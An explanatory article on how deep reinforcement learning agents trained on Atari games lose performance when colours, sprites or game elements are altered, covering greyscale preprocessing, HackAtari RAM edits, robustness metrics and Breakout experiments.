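# How Atari-playing reinforcement learning agents respond to changed colours, sprites and game elements

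## What an Atari agent sees and how it learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. One of the field's standard tests is a set of video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The program plays them from the screen image alone. By 2020 such programs had beaten the human reference score on every game in the usual set. From 2017 onwards, researchers also tested trained programs on slightly altered games, for example with a paddle in another colour or an extra shape on the background. Scores often collapsed, even where a person would have played on without trouble. The program gets much less information from the screen than a person does, and these failures have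 to be judged with that in mind.

### Agent, reward and policy

Researchers call the program an agent and the game its environment. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of coloured bricks near the top. Each brick the ball hits disappears and scores points. The player loses one of five lives for each missed ball, and the episode (one complete game) ends when none are left. At every step the agent receives an observation, here an image, and picks one of four actions: do nothing, press the fire button to serve the ball, move right or move left. The game then returns the next image and a reward, which is the number of points just scored.

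The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1, often 0.99. The agent needs a discounted sum of future rewards because rewards arrive late. In Breakout, the points come when the ball reaches a brick, some time after the paddle movement that sent it there.

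The agent learns only from reward, and nothing identifies the paddle or the ball for it. The reward is often coarser than the game's score. Stable-Baselines3, a widely used collection of training code, includes clipping every reward to −1, 0 or 1 among its standard Atari steps. In Breakout, a brick from the top rows scores seven points and one from the bottom rows scores one, but with clipping both count as 1 in training.

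### The Arcade Learning Environment

Nearly all of this work uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2013. It runs the original games in an emulator called Stella, passes the agent's actions to the emulated console, and returns the screen and the reward. It covers more than 100 games, according to Hugging Face's *Atari Environment* documentation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) call it the most widely used benchmark for reinforcement learning on tasks where an agent must pick out objects and work out how they relate.

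According to the older Gym library documentation, an agent can receive the colour screen image, a grey version of it, or the 128 bytes of the console's working memory. Most of the tests that follow use pixel agents, whose only input is the screen image.

Atari games are deterministic, so the same button presses at the same moments produce the same game. Gym's documentation points out that an agent could therefore score very well by memorising one good sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. The ALE counters this with sticky actions. On each frame, with a default probability of 0.25, the emulator repeats the previous action regardless of what the agent has just chosen. According to ALE's *Environment Specifications*, this value was chosen because it was the highest at which human play-testers noticed no lag in the controls. Sticky actions make the timing of a game unpredictable, so a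 memorised sequence soon goes wrong, but they don't change how the game looks.

### From the screen to the network

The picture goes through several steps before it reaches the network. These steps vary a little between libraries but have barely changed in a decade. Stable-Baselines3 still describes its version as following the 2015 *Nature* paper that made Atari agents famous.

The console draws a colour frame 160 pixels wide and 210 high about 60 times a second. On the American version, each pixel takes one of 128 colours, according to ALE's *FAQ*. The agent chooses an action once every four frames, and the emulator repeats it for all four. Many Atari games draw some objects only on alternate frames, so a single frame may lack an object that a person would see as flickering. To handle this, Gymnasium, the library that succeeded Gym, takes the last two of the four frames in greyscale and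 keeps the brighter value at each pixel.

The preprocessing then shrinks the image to 84 by 84 pixels, which reduces 33,600 values to 7,056, or about a fifth as many. Gymnasium's method averages the old pixels that fall under each new one. This matters for small objects such as the ball in the tennis game Pong, which *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) lists as 2 pixels wide and 4 high. After shrinking, the ball covers about one pixel by one and a half, and its edges blend with whatever lies behind it.

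A single image does not show which way a ball is moving, so the last step stacks the four most recent grey images into one input of 84 × 84 × 4 numbers. With the images four frames apart, the stack covers roughly a fifth of a second of play, which is enough for the network to extract direction and speed.

### Colour becomes brightness

The conversion to grey replaces three numbers per pixel, the amounts of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255, with one. OpenCV's *Color conversions* page gives the usual formula for this luminance, or brightness:

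Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

Green contributes most to brightness and blue least, roughly in line with the sensitivity of the human eye. Pure red and pure blue, which a person might call equally vivid, have brightness values of 76 and 29. A brick-like red with the values (200, 72, 72) has a brightness of 59.8 + 42.3 + 8.2 = 110.3, which the computer stores as 110. A plain grey of (110, 110, 110) is also stored as 110. A person can tell these two colours apart at a glance, but the agent receives the same number for both, so no amount of training can teach it to distinguish them.

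Not every library does the conversion in the same place. Stable-Baselines3 takes the colour frame and applies OpenCV's function. PettingZoo, a library for games with several agents, uses the same three weights. Gymnasium instead asks the ALE for a picture that is already grey. In the copy of the ALE's source code in Docs.rs' *ale-sys 0.1.2*, the emulator produces that picture by looking up each pixel's colour code in a fixed table of greys, so no formula runs during play, and the entries in the table may differ slightly from OpenCV's results. A few programs depart much further from the norm. One Atari wrapper on GitHub gives blue a weight of 0.7152 and green only 0.0722, nearly the reverse of the usual order, and that changes which colours look alike:

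| Colour (R, G, B) | Brightness, OpenCV weights | Brightness, GitHub wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Muted red (200, 72, 72) | 110.3 | 99.2 |
| Grey (110, 110, 110) | 110.0 | 110.0 |
| Pure red (255, 0, 0) | 76.2 | 54.2 |
| Pure green (0, 255, 0) | 149.7 | 18.4 |
| Pure blue (0, 0, 255) | 29.1 | 182.4 |

A standard pixel agent sees a change of colour only as a change of brightness. Some recolourings are therefore invisible to it, while others change its input much more than a person would expect from looking at the screen. If a designer puts the muted red paddle on a grey background of the same brightness, the paddle vanishes from the agent's input, and no policy could locate it from a single image. On a black background, the same paddle repainted pure blue stays visible, but with about a quarter of its former contrast. To interpret a recolouring test fairly, one has to check the grey values first,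 because a change of colour can do anything from leaving the agent's input unchanged to removing an object from it.

Hue can also carry information needed to play a game. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, cite an argument that ghost colour is crucial in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where it shows whether a ghost is dangerous or edible. An agent that sees only grey images has to get that information from brightness or shape.

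### From the image to an action

The stack of images goes into a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across them. Each filter is a grid of learned weights. At each position, the network multiplies the brightness values under the filter by these weights and adds up the results. The total is large where the images contain a particular pattern, such as a bright horizontal bar on a dark background.

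The network from the 2015 *Nature* paper remains the usual choice. It starts with three layers of filters. The first has 32 filters, each covering 8 by 8 pixels across all four images, and the next two combine those responses into larger patterns. A layer of 512 units then receives the third layer's full output, and the output layer produces one number for each action, four in Breakout. The network has about 1.7 million adjustable weights.

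Two properties of this design matter when a game is altered. First, a filter's response depends on brightness. On a black background, a bar with brightness 29 produces only about a quarter of the raw response of a bar with brightness 110, and a weak response can fall below the threshold at which the layer passes anything on. If only one of these bars appears in training, nothing pushes the network to treat the two alike. Second, although the filters work the same way everywhere on the screen, the 512-unit layer has separate weights for each location, so a network that handles an object well in its usual place may not handle it well elsewhere.

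### The algorithms

The network determines what an agent can compute, and the learning algorithm determines how its weights change. Six algorithms recur in the tests:

- DQN (deep Q-network) learns a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, an estimate of the return that will follow, and normally picks the action with the highest value. After each step it moves the estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new situation s′. This correction is called a Bellman update.
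- C51 predicts a spread of possible returns, divided into 51 levels, where DQN predicts only the average.
- i-DQN trains a chain of value functions, each aimed at the one before it, so that it learns several successive Bellman updates at once.
- A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) learns a policy directly, together with an estimate of how good each situation is. Many copies of the agent play in parallel and update one shared network.
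- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) also learns a policy directly, and limits how far any single update can move it, which keeps training stable.
- IMPALA spreads play over many machines that send their experience to a central learner, and corrects for the fact that this experience comes from slightly outdated policies.

In Blüml and colleagues' experiments, IMPALA also has a more complex network than the other pixel agents, which share the one from 2015, so comparing IMPALA with DQN is partly a comparison of networks. The agents trained for 200 million frames per game with sticky actions on. This is 50 million decisions, or about 39 days of continuous play at the console's normal speed.

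### Why a high score says little about generalisation

After those 39 days, researchers usually let the agent play more episodes of the same game and report its average score. In most of machine learning, this would count as testing on the training data. Researchers test an image classifier on photographs they kept out of its training. A new episode of Breakout is a much weaker check. Sticky actions and a random delay at the start change the ball's path, but the paddle's brightness, the rows of bricks and the empty background are the same as in training.

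Suppose two networks have learned to keep the paddle under the ball. One identifies the paddle as a short bar that slides along the bottom, whatever its shade. The other responds to any patch near the bottom with a brightness close to 110. The paddle is the only such patch in the original game, so both networks always choose the same action there and earn the same score. Even a million more episodes would not reveal the difference, but darkening the paddle would, because the network that relies on brightness could no longer find it.

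In this invented case, brightness is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the right action in training but that the task does not depend on. Blüml and colleagues describe agents that use shortcuts as selecting "the right actions for the wrong reasons". Training does not inherently remove shortcuts, because the reward is equally high whichever cue the network uses, so the network tends to learn the cue that is easiest to extract from the pixels. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues make this point by citing Hermann and colleagues (2024), who report that networks trained on images rely on the feature that is simplest to decode, even when another would be more informative.

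A changed game can expose a shortcut because it separates cues that always occurred together in training. Researchers usually use a zero-shot test, in which the agent plays the changed game with no further training. A lower score does not prove that the agent learned a shortcut, because the new version may be harder even for a player who understood the original perfectly, or the conversion to grey may have erased something the player needs.

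## How a changed game is built and scored

A variation is a changed version of a game that the agent learned in its original form. Some variations are visual changes, which alter how the game looks but not its rules or motion. Others are gameplay changes, which alter how objects move, behave or earn points. The source code of the Atari games is proprietary, so researchers have only the machine code from the cartridge. Instead of editing the source, they can alter the picture that the program produces or the memory it uses while running, or rewrite the game from scratch.

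### Changing the picture

The simplest method is to paint a shape over some of the frame's pixels, using a few lines of code between the emulator and the agent. This works in any game and can add or cover anything on the screen, but it does not change the game itself, so a brick painted into Breakout would not stop the ball. Preprocessing can also erase a dark patch painted on only one frame, because it keeps the brighter value of each pixel from two successive frames.

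Pixel remapping replaces one colour value with another wherever it occurs. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced a toolkit of the same name for altering Atari games, including a script that swaps screen colours at random. The script works in every ALE game because it doesn't depend on how the game runs. For the same reason, it can't recolour two objects separately if they share a colour, and a swap can give an object the colour of its background. Processing every frame is slow, so the developers recommend remapping for testing and building fixed datasets, and a faster method for training.

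### Editing the console's memory

The faster method is the RAM edit, which overwrites some of the numbers in the console's working memory (RAM) while the game runs. This takes almost no extra time. The RAM has 128 bytes, or cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. The game's program uses them to store facts that change during play, such as positions, speeds and colours.

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a ten-lane road. Cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the ten cars, and writing 0, the code for black, into all of them makes every car black. This change is purely visual because the cars' positions and speeds depend on other cells. Cells 33 to 43 control the cars' movement. Writing the same number into all of them changes the gameplay by making the cars drive in line with one another.

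Some edits fail because the program recalculates many of its variables as it runs. In Pong, cells 21 and 50 both hold the position of the opponent's paddle. Writing to cell 21 moves the paddle, but Delfosse and colleagues found that a number written to cell 50 has no effect, because the program doesn't use it and overwrites it at the next step. Cell 50 apparently holds only a copy that the program recalculates from other values.

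The game program keeps updating its memory, so it may overwrite a new value even if the edit was made in the right cell. HackAtari therefore repeats many edits at every step. It makes others only when a game restarts, for instance to load a different maze, and it can also change the reward it passes to the agent. Edits can also depend on the state of the game. To build a Pong opponent that stands still after returning the ball, HackAtari reads the cell for the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, writes the opponent's previous vertical position back into memory.

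HackAtari began with 50 variations of 16 games. By 2025, according to Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, it had more than 224 variations of over 33 games. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents on HackAtari variations of 13 games.

RAM edits can have side effects. HackAtari's *Modifications* page warns that in the submarine game Seaquest, stray projectiles can still kill the player after an edit removes all the enemies, and that the developers have found no fix. Another edit straightens the river in River Raid, but objects still appear at their usual positions and may be out of reach. Variation names can also mislead. Pong's "hidden enemy" removes the opponent only from the list of detected objects that some agents receive, so an ordinary pixel agent still sees it.

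Other changes can't be made by editing RAM, because RAM doesn't hold everything in a game. An edit can switch a character to another sprite, the small picture that represents it on the screen, but only if that picture is already on the cartridge. HackAtari, for example, turns the player in the maze game Amidar into a paint roller. In Kangaroo, an edit can't move the ladders that the player climbs, because their positions are not in RAM.

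Some cartridges contain variants by the original programmers, which the ALE can switch on, but researchers are then limited to the changes those programmers included. Rewriting the game removes this limit. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) reprogrammed Kangaroo for *JAXtari*, a collection of Atari games rewritten from scratch, so they can move the ladders, though their versions of games may differ from the originals in timing or collisions.

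### Turning scores into comparable numbers

A strong Freeway player scores about 30 points and a strong River Raid player more than 15,000. The human-normalised score puts both on one scale, where random play is 0 and a reference human is 1:

human-normalised score = (A − R) / |H − R|

Here A is the agent's average score, R is the score of random play, and H is the human's score.

An agent's human-normalised score depends heavily on which humans it is compared with. A Pong match goes to 21 points, and the raw score is the player's points minus the opponent's. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues report raw scores of 18 for a PPO agent, −20.62 for random play, 14.6 for professional game testers from an earlier study, and −15.19 for people they recruited online. Dividing the agent's lead over random play by the humans' lead gives a normalised score of 38.62 / 35.22 = 1.1 against the professionals and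 38.62 / 5.43 = 7.1 against the amateurs.

Variations are also harder to score because H, the human score, usually comes from the original game. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues assume the same human score on every variation, though they acknowledge that it would be better to measure it. This assumption can be quite inaccurate. When all the cars in Freeway stand still, IMPALA averages 35 crossings, slightly fewer than the amateurs' 35.8 on the same variation. Using the professionals' score of 29.6 on the original game would make IMPALA appear superhuman, at about 1.2 times the human score.

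The game-normalised score leaves humans out and divides the score on the variation, V, by the score on the original, O:

game-normalised score = V / O

A PPO agent that drops from 31 to 25 in Freeway when the cars turn black gets 0.81, meaning that it kept 81% of its score. This works in Freeway because random play scores 0 there. The performance change (PC) also handles games in which it doesn't. It first subtracts random play's score on each version, written Rᵥ for the variation and Rₒ for the original:

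PC = [(V − Rᵥ) − (O − Rₒ)] / |O − Rₒ|

For an agent that beats random play on the original game, a PC of 0 means no change, and a PC of 1 means its lead over random play doubled. A PC of −1 means the agent only matches random play, and a lower PC means it does worse.

When the Pong opponent stands still after each return, PPO's score falls from 18 to −15, roughly the difference between winning 21–3 and losing 6–21. Random play scores −20.62 on both versions, so:

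PC = [(−15 + 20.62) − (18 + 20.62)] / |18 + 20.62| = (5.62 − 38.62) / 38.62 = −0.85

The agent has lost 85% of its lead over random play. Rounding the random-play score to −20 gives −0.87, an 87% loss, so a small error in that score makes little difference here.

The simple ratio is −15 / 18 = −0.83. It looks almost the same, but only by coincidence. A ratio of 1 means no change and 0 means a complete loss, so −0.83 would be a loss of 183%, which has no useful meaning. The problem is clearer in the amateurs' results. They improved from −15.19 to −12.2, but the ratio is 0.80, which looks like a loss of 20%, while PC is +0.55.

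The ratio is misleading because the zero point of a Pong score is arbitrary. Adding 21 to every score would not change the matches, but it would raise the amateurs' ratio from 0.80 to 1.51. PC would stay at +0.55 because the added points cancel in each subtraction.

The table applies both measures to scores reported by Blüml, Tatai and colleagues:

| Player and variation | Original | Variation | Random play, original → variation | Ratio | PC |
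|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Freeway, black cars | 31 | 25 | 0 → 0 | 0.81 | −0.19 |
| PPO, Pong, opponent stops after returns | 18 | −15 | −20.62 → −20.62 | −0.83 | −0.85 |
| Amateurs, Pong, opponent stops after returns | −15.19 | −12.2 | −20.62 → −20.62 | 0.80 | +0.55 |
| PPO, Asterix, character becomes Obelix | 8,588 | 5,594 | 219 → 2,063 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| Amateurs, Boxing, player turns red | −2.75 | −0.93 | 1.50 → 1.06 | 0.34 | +0.53 |

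The denominator uses an absolute value because O − Rₒ can be negative. In the Boxing row, the amateurs started below random play, so without the absolute value their improvement would count as a loss.

PC compares each player only with itself, so it can't rank players. A three-point gain in Pong gives the amateurs a PC of +0.55 but would give PPO only +0.08, because PPO started with a much higher score. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues therefore ask for the scores on both versions alongside PC. They also report PC's absolute value, since gains in some games can otherwise cancel losses in others.

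PC also cannot distinguish a change in how the agent plays from a change in how the game awards points. One River Raid variation deducts 80 points for shooting a fuel depot, instead of awarding 20. An agent that played as before would score 100 fewer points per depot, and it cannot know about the new rule when the game starts. A person could notice the score falling and stop shooting depots, but an agent in a zero-shot test no longer learns from rewards. A lower score in this variation is therefore weak evidence about what the agent understood of the original game.

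### Averaging over games and runs

A single game can largely determine a plain average over many games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes two agents whose human-normalised scores above 50 in James Bond pull up their averages over 55 games. The median, by contrast, could stay the same even if an agent scored zero on nearly half the games.

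"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean (IQM), which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. Suppose eight runs score 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.5 and 12. The mean is about 2.0, mostly because of the last run. The IQM, the average of the middle four, is 0.65.

The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the lowest quarter of runs, so how badly those runs went doesn't affect it. Scores for each game are therefore still necessary in robustness tests, because an agent that collapses completely in a few games can have the same IQM as one that only does badly in them.

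A confidence interval shows how much the IQM might change if someone repeated the experiment. The usual way to calculate it is the stratified bootstrap. Suppose an agent has three training runs in each of 17 games. For each game, a computer draws three runs at random with replacement, so one run may appear twice and another not at all. It then calculates the IQM of all 51 results and repeats this thousands of times. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these IQMs.

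The bootstrap resamples existing runs, so three runs allow only ten different combinations per game. Agarwal and colleagues found that the intervals were too narrow with three runs but reliable with ten runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise recommends the bootstrap as the default, but cautions that it usually needs more data than other methods to give tight intervals.

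### Controls for a sound test

A drop in score can have several causes besides a shortcut. Five controls help to rule them out: random play on the variation, an agent trained on the variation, human players, several training runs, and a stated sticky-action setting. The first HackAtari study included the first three, with PPO agents trained for 10 million frames:

| Variation | PPO, original | PPO, zero-shot on variation | PPO, trained on variation | People, original | People, variation | Random play, variation |
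|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, black cars | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 | 0 |
| Pong, opponent stops after returns | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 | −20.1 |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 | −10.8 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 | 0 |

Judging how much skill an agent kept on a changed game requires knowing what random play scores on the same variation. In Asterix, changing the character to Obelix raises random play's score from 219 to 2,063. PPO scores 5,594 on this variation, which is 65% of its original score, but that percentage overstates the skill it kept because random button presses would earn more than a third of those points.

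Training an agent on the variation tests whether a network with the same input can learn the changed game at all. In Freeway, PPO scores 32.7 when trained with black cars, so the grey images still contain the information it needs, and its zero-shot score of 24.6 reflects a failure to transfer what it had learned. The zero-shot scores of 0 in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong don't support the same conclusion, because PPO also scores 0 after training on those variations. Removing the enemies makes Kangaroo easier for a person who knows where to go, but it also removes the points for punching them, so an agent that learns only from reward may never receive any. Delfosse and colleagues similarly attribute the zero-shot failures to the agents never having been rewarded for reaching the end of the level.

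Researchers can test human players to check that a variation is no harder than the original. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues define a simplification as a change that leaves people's scores the same or higher. One-armed Boxing fails this test because people's scores dropped from 0.6 to −12.8, slightly below random play. PPO scored 82.2 after training on it, so the variation is learnable. Human scores can't replace those of an agent trained on the variation, because people see the game in colour and their scores can't show whether the conversion to grey has hidden something. People who play the original first also have more practice by the time they play the variation.

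Researchers train several networks with the same algorithm so that their conclusions about it don't depend on the peculiarities of one network. Each run starts from a different random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the random events in training. Two runs may settle on different cues that work equally well in the original game. Playing more episodes with one trained network gives a more accurate score for that network but doesn't show how another would score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote". Three seeds are common in this field because training is expensive, and *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* uses five.

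The sticky-action setting affects whether results from different studies are comparable. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues kept the probability of a repeated action at 0.25 during testing. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues trained with 0.25 but tested mainly with 0, so that random repeats would not obscure the effect of each variation. However, episodes without sticky actions can be very similar to one another, so thirty of them may hold much less information than thirty independent episodes would.

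The two studies got very different results for C51 in Pong when the opponent stops after its returns. Without sticky actions, its score went from 20.81 to 18, a PC of about −0.07 if random play again scores −20.62, which suggests that the change had little effect on C51. With sticky actions, its score went from 5 to −13, a PC of −0.70, which suggests that it lost most of its skill. Sticky actions may not explain the whole gap, because the studies also report different training lengths, 40 million frames without sticky actions and 200 million with them.

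## Breakout: added shapes and a recoloured paddle, ball and bricks

Breakout is a good game for testing what an agent has learned because playing it well depends on very little of the screen. The player has to see the ball and the paddle, and it helps to know which bricks are left. The rest of the screen is a score, a grey border and a large black area. The tests below change how part of the screen looks but keep the rules the same, unlike the alternative game modes on the Breakout cartridge.

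### Shapes on the background

Gamrian and Goldberg (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, trained an A3C agent on the ordinary game until it scored about 300 points, which took 43 million frames. Their network differed slightly from the usual one. It received a single 80 by 80 image at each step instead of a stack of four, and followed the ball's motion with a recurrent layer, which carries information over from one step to the next. The trained agent then played four versions of Breakout with something extra on the screen:

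- a rectangle the size of a brick, always in the same place
- a square that jumped between three positions, moving every 1,000 steps
- green lines of different sizes
- diagonal lines on the left side.

None of the added shapes affects the ball. The agent scored 302 on the original game and 3, 0, 2 and 0 on the four altered versions. Random play scores about 1.3, so the agent had lost all useful skill. The figures come from single test games, but the gap is too wide to be luck.

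The green lines make the game a little harder to see because they cover part of the ball in some frames, but the rectangle doesn't cause this problem. Networks trained from scratch with the rectangle on the screen reliably scored over 300, so the altered picture still contained everything an agent needs to play well.

The collapse probably occurred because the network was never trained to ignore a bright patch that stays in the rectangle's position. Its filters respond to a rectangle much as they respond to a brick or a paddle, and in the original game that position was black except when the ball passed through it.

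### Further training on the altered game

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing network on a new task, in the hope that it will need less training than a new network. Gamrian and Goldberg tried four forms of it. In the simplest, they retrained every layer. In the second, they reset the output layers to random values before retraining every layer. In the other two, they froze the convolutional layers and retrained the rest, starting from either its old weights or random ones. They trained each network for 60 million frames and averaged the results over three runs.

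None of the four did better than training from scratch, and at best a fine-tuned network needed as many frames as a new one. With the added rectangle, fine-tuned networks struggled to pass 200 points in the time new networks took to pass 300, and the fine-tuned networks' results varied widely from run to run.

The agent's old weights were sometimes a worse starting point for retraining than random ones, which is in some ways more surprising than the collapse itself. If the agent had learned to track the ball with the paddle and was only confused by the rectangle, a little retraining should have been enough. Gamrian and Goldberg attribute the result to overfitting, meaning that the network had adapted to incidental details of the original images.

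A lack of exploration may also have played a part. The researchers noticed that the agent learned to score with as few actions as possible. A well-trained policy often gives one action nearly all the probability, so on a changed screen it may repeat the same wrong move and rarely reach the reward that would correct it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the networks with frozen filters and random later layers had no settled policy to unlearn, and they didn't learn faster than fresh networks either. The filters seem to have helped little or not at all.

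### Translating the picture back

Gamrian and Goldberg then left the agent unchanged and changed its input. They trained a second network, G, to turn each frame t of an altered game into the matching frame of the original. The agent's policy π(a | s), which chose an action a given an original frame s, then used G(t) as s, giving π(a | G(t)).

No matching pairs of frames are available, so the translator has to learn from one set of images from the original game and a separate set from the altered game. A generative adversarial network (GAN) can use unpaired sets like these. Its generator produces images and its discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones, which pushes the generator towards convincing images of the original game.

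A convincing picture is not enough, however, because the ball might be in the wrong place. The method therefore trains a second translator in the opposite direction and requires a round trip to return the starting image:

G₂(G₁(t)) ≈ t

Cycle consistency requires G₂ to reconstruct the original frame from G₁'s output. If G₁ lost the ball's position, G₂ could not restore it, so the requirement pushes the translator to preserve what is in the frame while changing its style.

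An untrained agent supplied the images, 100,000 frames from each altered game. During training, Gamrian and Goldberg repeatedly let the old agent play through the translator, and they kept the version that gave the highest score. They used a GAN design called UNIT for their main results and compared it with another, CycleGAN:

| Added to the screen | No translation | UNIT, main result | UNIT, comparison | CycleGAN, comparison |
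|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rectangle | 3 | 362 | 399 | 26 |
| Moving square | 0 | 300 | 300 | 360 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 | 314 | 273 |
| Diagonals | 0 | 338 | 338 | 253 |

With UNIT, the agent recovered its full score on every version without changing its weights. CycleGAN also worked on three of the four versions, but the agent scored only 26 with the fixed rectangle, so recovery depends on the quality of the translator. The scores are probably somewhat inflated, since each is the best of many attempts on the same game used to select the translator.

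Gamrian and Goldberg report that the method also needed a hundred times fewer game frames than training a new agent. That figure includes the 100,000 frames they collected but not the games played to choose between translators. In a similar experiment with a racing game, they estimated that those games took another 150,000 frames. Even with that many added, the method would still use far fewer frames than training a new agent.

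The recovery shows that the agent failed at turning pixels into the network's internal description of the game. The policy's later steps still worked, and the altered frames still held the information they needed. The recovery doesn't show that the agent understood Breakout, because the translator restores the original look of the whole screen, including any incidental cue the agent had come to depend on. An agent that recognised the paddle only by its exact shade would recover just as well as one that recognised it by its shape and movement.

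The translator sometimes left out the ball and often added, removed or smudged bricks, but the agent still scored 300 or more. It could evidently cope with many errors in the wall of bricks, even though one extra rectangle elsewhere had ruined its play.

Translation works less well when the new game contains elements the old one lacked. Gamrian and Goldberg trained an agent to score over 10,000 on the first level of Road Fighter, a Nintendo racing game. It scored 0 on the next three levels, which have the same rules but different backgrounds and road widths. Translating frames from those levels to look like the first level raised its scores to 5,350, 5,350 and 2,050. Part of the shortfall came from colourful bonus cars, which give 1,000 points each when hit. The translation turned them red, like the first level's ordinary obstacles, and the agent steered around them. New agents then imitated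 a few games played by the agent with translated frames, before learning from reward as usual. They passed 10,000 points on all three levels after 13 to 39 million frames of play, compared with 54 to 159 million for agents trained from scratch.

Gamrian and Goldberg contrast their approach with *Schema Networks* (Kansky and colleagues, 2017), which had already transferred skills to modified versions of Breakout without retraining. A Schema Network learns a causal model of how objects affect one another. Its input is a description of the objects instead of raw pixels, so it avoids the visual problem that made the A3C agent fail.

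### Red bricks, and a red paddle and ball

Adding a shape puts something on the screen that the agent has never seen. Recolouring is a milder test, because every object keeps its place, size and motion. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues used HackAtari to make all the bricks red in one variation and the paddle and ball red in another. They tested the five algorithms DQN, C51, i-DQN, PPO and IMPALA, along with M-DQN, a version of DQN with an extra reward term that steadies training. In the table, the performance change (PC) follows each score in brackets, calculated with the study's own figures for random play:

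| Algorithm | Original | All bricks red | Paddle and ball red |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 123 | 144 (+0.18) | 4 (−0.98) |
| C51 | 41 | 23 (−0.44) | 2 (−0.97) |
| i-DQN | 259 | 103 (−0.60) | 8 (−0.97) |
| M-DQN | 284 | 261 (−0.08) | 15 (−0.95) |
| PPO | 391 | 413 (+0.06) | 4 (−0.99) |
| IMPALA | 303 | 247 (−0.18) | 76 (−0.75) |

With red bricks, only i-DQN clearly got worse, falling from 259 to 103. For the other five agents, the 95% confidence intervals for the original and red-brick versions overlap, so DQN's apparent gain and C51's apparent loss may both be noise.

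With a red paddle and ball, by contrast, five of the six agents played very poorly. PPO scored 47 times as much as the amateur players on the original game, but with the new colours it scored less than half as much as they did. The amateurs' score rose slightly, from 8.35 to 10.31. IMPALA's score fell from 303 to 76, which was still about five times that of the next best agent.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues suggest that features of IMPALA's training method, such as its correction for outdated experience and its smoother updates, made it more robust. Its larger network may also have helped. The paper doesn't establish the cause, partly because the main text describes PPO's network as the standard one from 2015, while the appendix describes it as an IMPALA-style network. If the appendix is right, the network alone can't explain why IMPALA kept so much more of its score than PPO did.

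This test also doesn't show whether the ball's or the paddle's new colour mattered, because the score would be near zero if the agent lost track of either or both. Recolouring one at a time would separate these possibilities.

### What the new colours look like in grey

The paddle and ball are already a muted red in the original game, with RGB values of (200, 72, 72) in the ALE's standard palette and a brightness of 110. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, who used the same variation in their companion study, describe the new paddle as only "a little redder" than the normal one. Neither paper gives the new colour as numbers, so the exact change in brightness is unknown, but it can be roughly estimated.

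A redder red contains less green and blue. The brightest red with neither is pure red, which has a brightness of 76. If the new red has no green or blue, the paddle and ball lose at least 31% of their contrast with the black background. That could be a serious loss for the ball, which is small and blurred. A person would still see the paddle as a red bar at the bottom of the screen.

The same calculation for the bricks gives a surprising result. The six rows have different colours, and HackAtari offers the same list of named colours for bricks as for the paddle and ball, so the red is presumably the same one. With a brightness of 76, the rows would change as follows:

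| Row, from the top | Original colour (R, G, B) | Original brightness | Change if the new brightness is 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (200, 72, 72) | 110 | −31% |
| Orange | (198, 108, 58) | 129 | −41% |
| Ochre | (180, 122, 48) | 131 | −42% |
| Yellow | (162, 162, 42) | 148 | −49% |
| Green | (72, 160, 72) | 124 | −38% |
| Blue | (66, 72, 200) | 85 | −10% |

On this estimate, four of the six rows of bricks darken more than the paddle and ball do, and the bricks cover a far larger area. Yet PPO played as well as before with red bricks, while its play collapsed with a red paddle and ball. The damage therefore depends much less on how much the input changes than on whether the changed pixels belong to something the agent uses to choose its next move.

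### The companion study

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues found the same pattern with somewhat different numbers:

| Algorithm | Original | All bricks red | Paddle and ball red |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 177 | 277 | 14 |
| C51 | 379 | 345 | 12.5 |
| PPO | 290 | 306 | 52 |

PPO kept 52 of its 290 points (18%) in this study and 4 of 391 (1%) in the companion study. The two studies used nearly the same settings for PPO, but the companion study trained it for 40 million frames rather than 200 million and tested it without sticky actions.

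Either difference could account for the gap. An agent that trains five times as long on one shade of paddle may depend more on that shade. Sticky actions make play harder for an agent that is already unsure where the ball is, because a repeated action can carry the paddle past the point where it should stop. Finding out which difference matters more would require testing the same trained agents under both settings.

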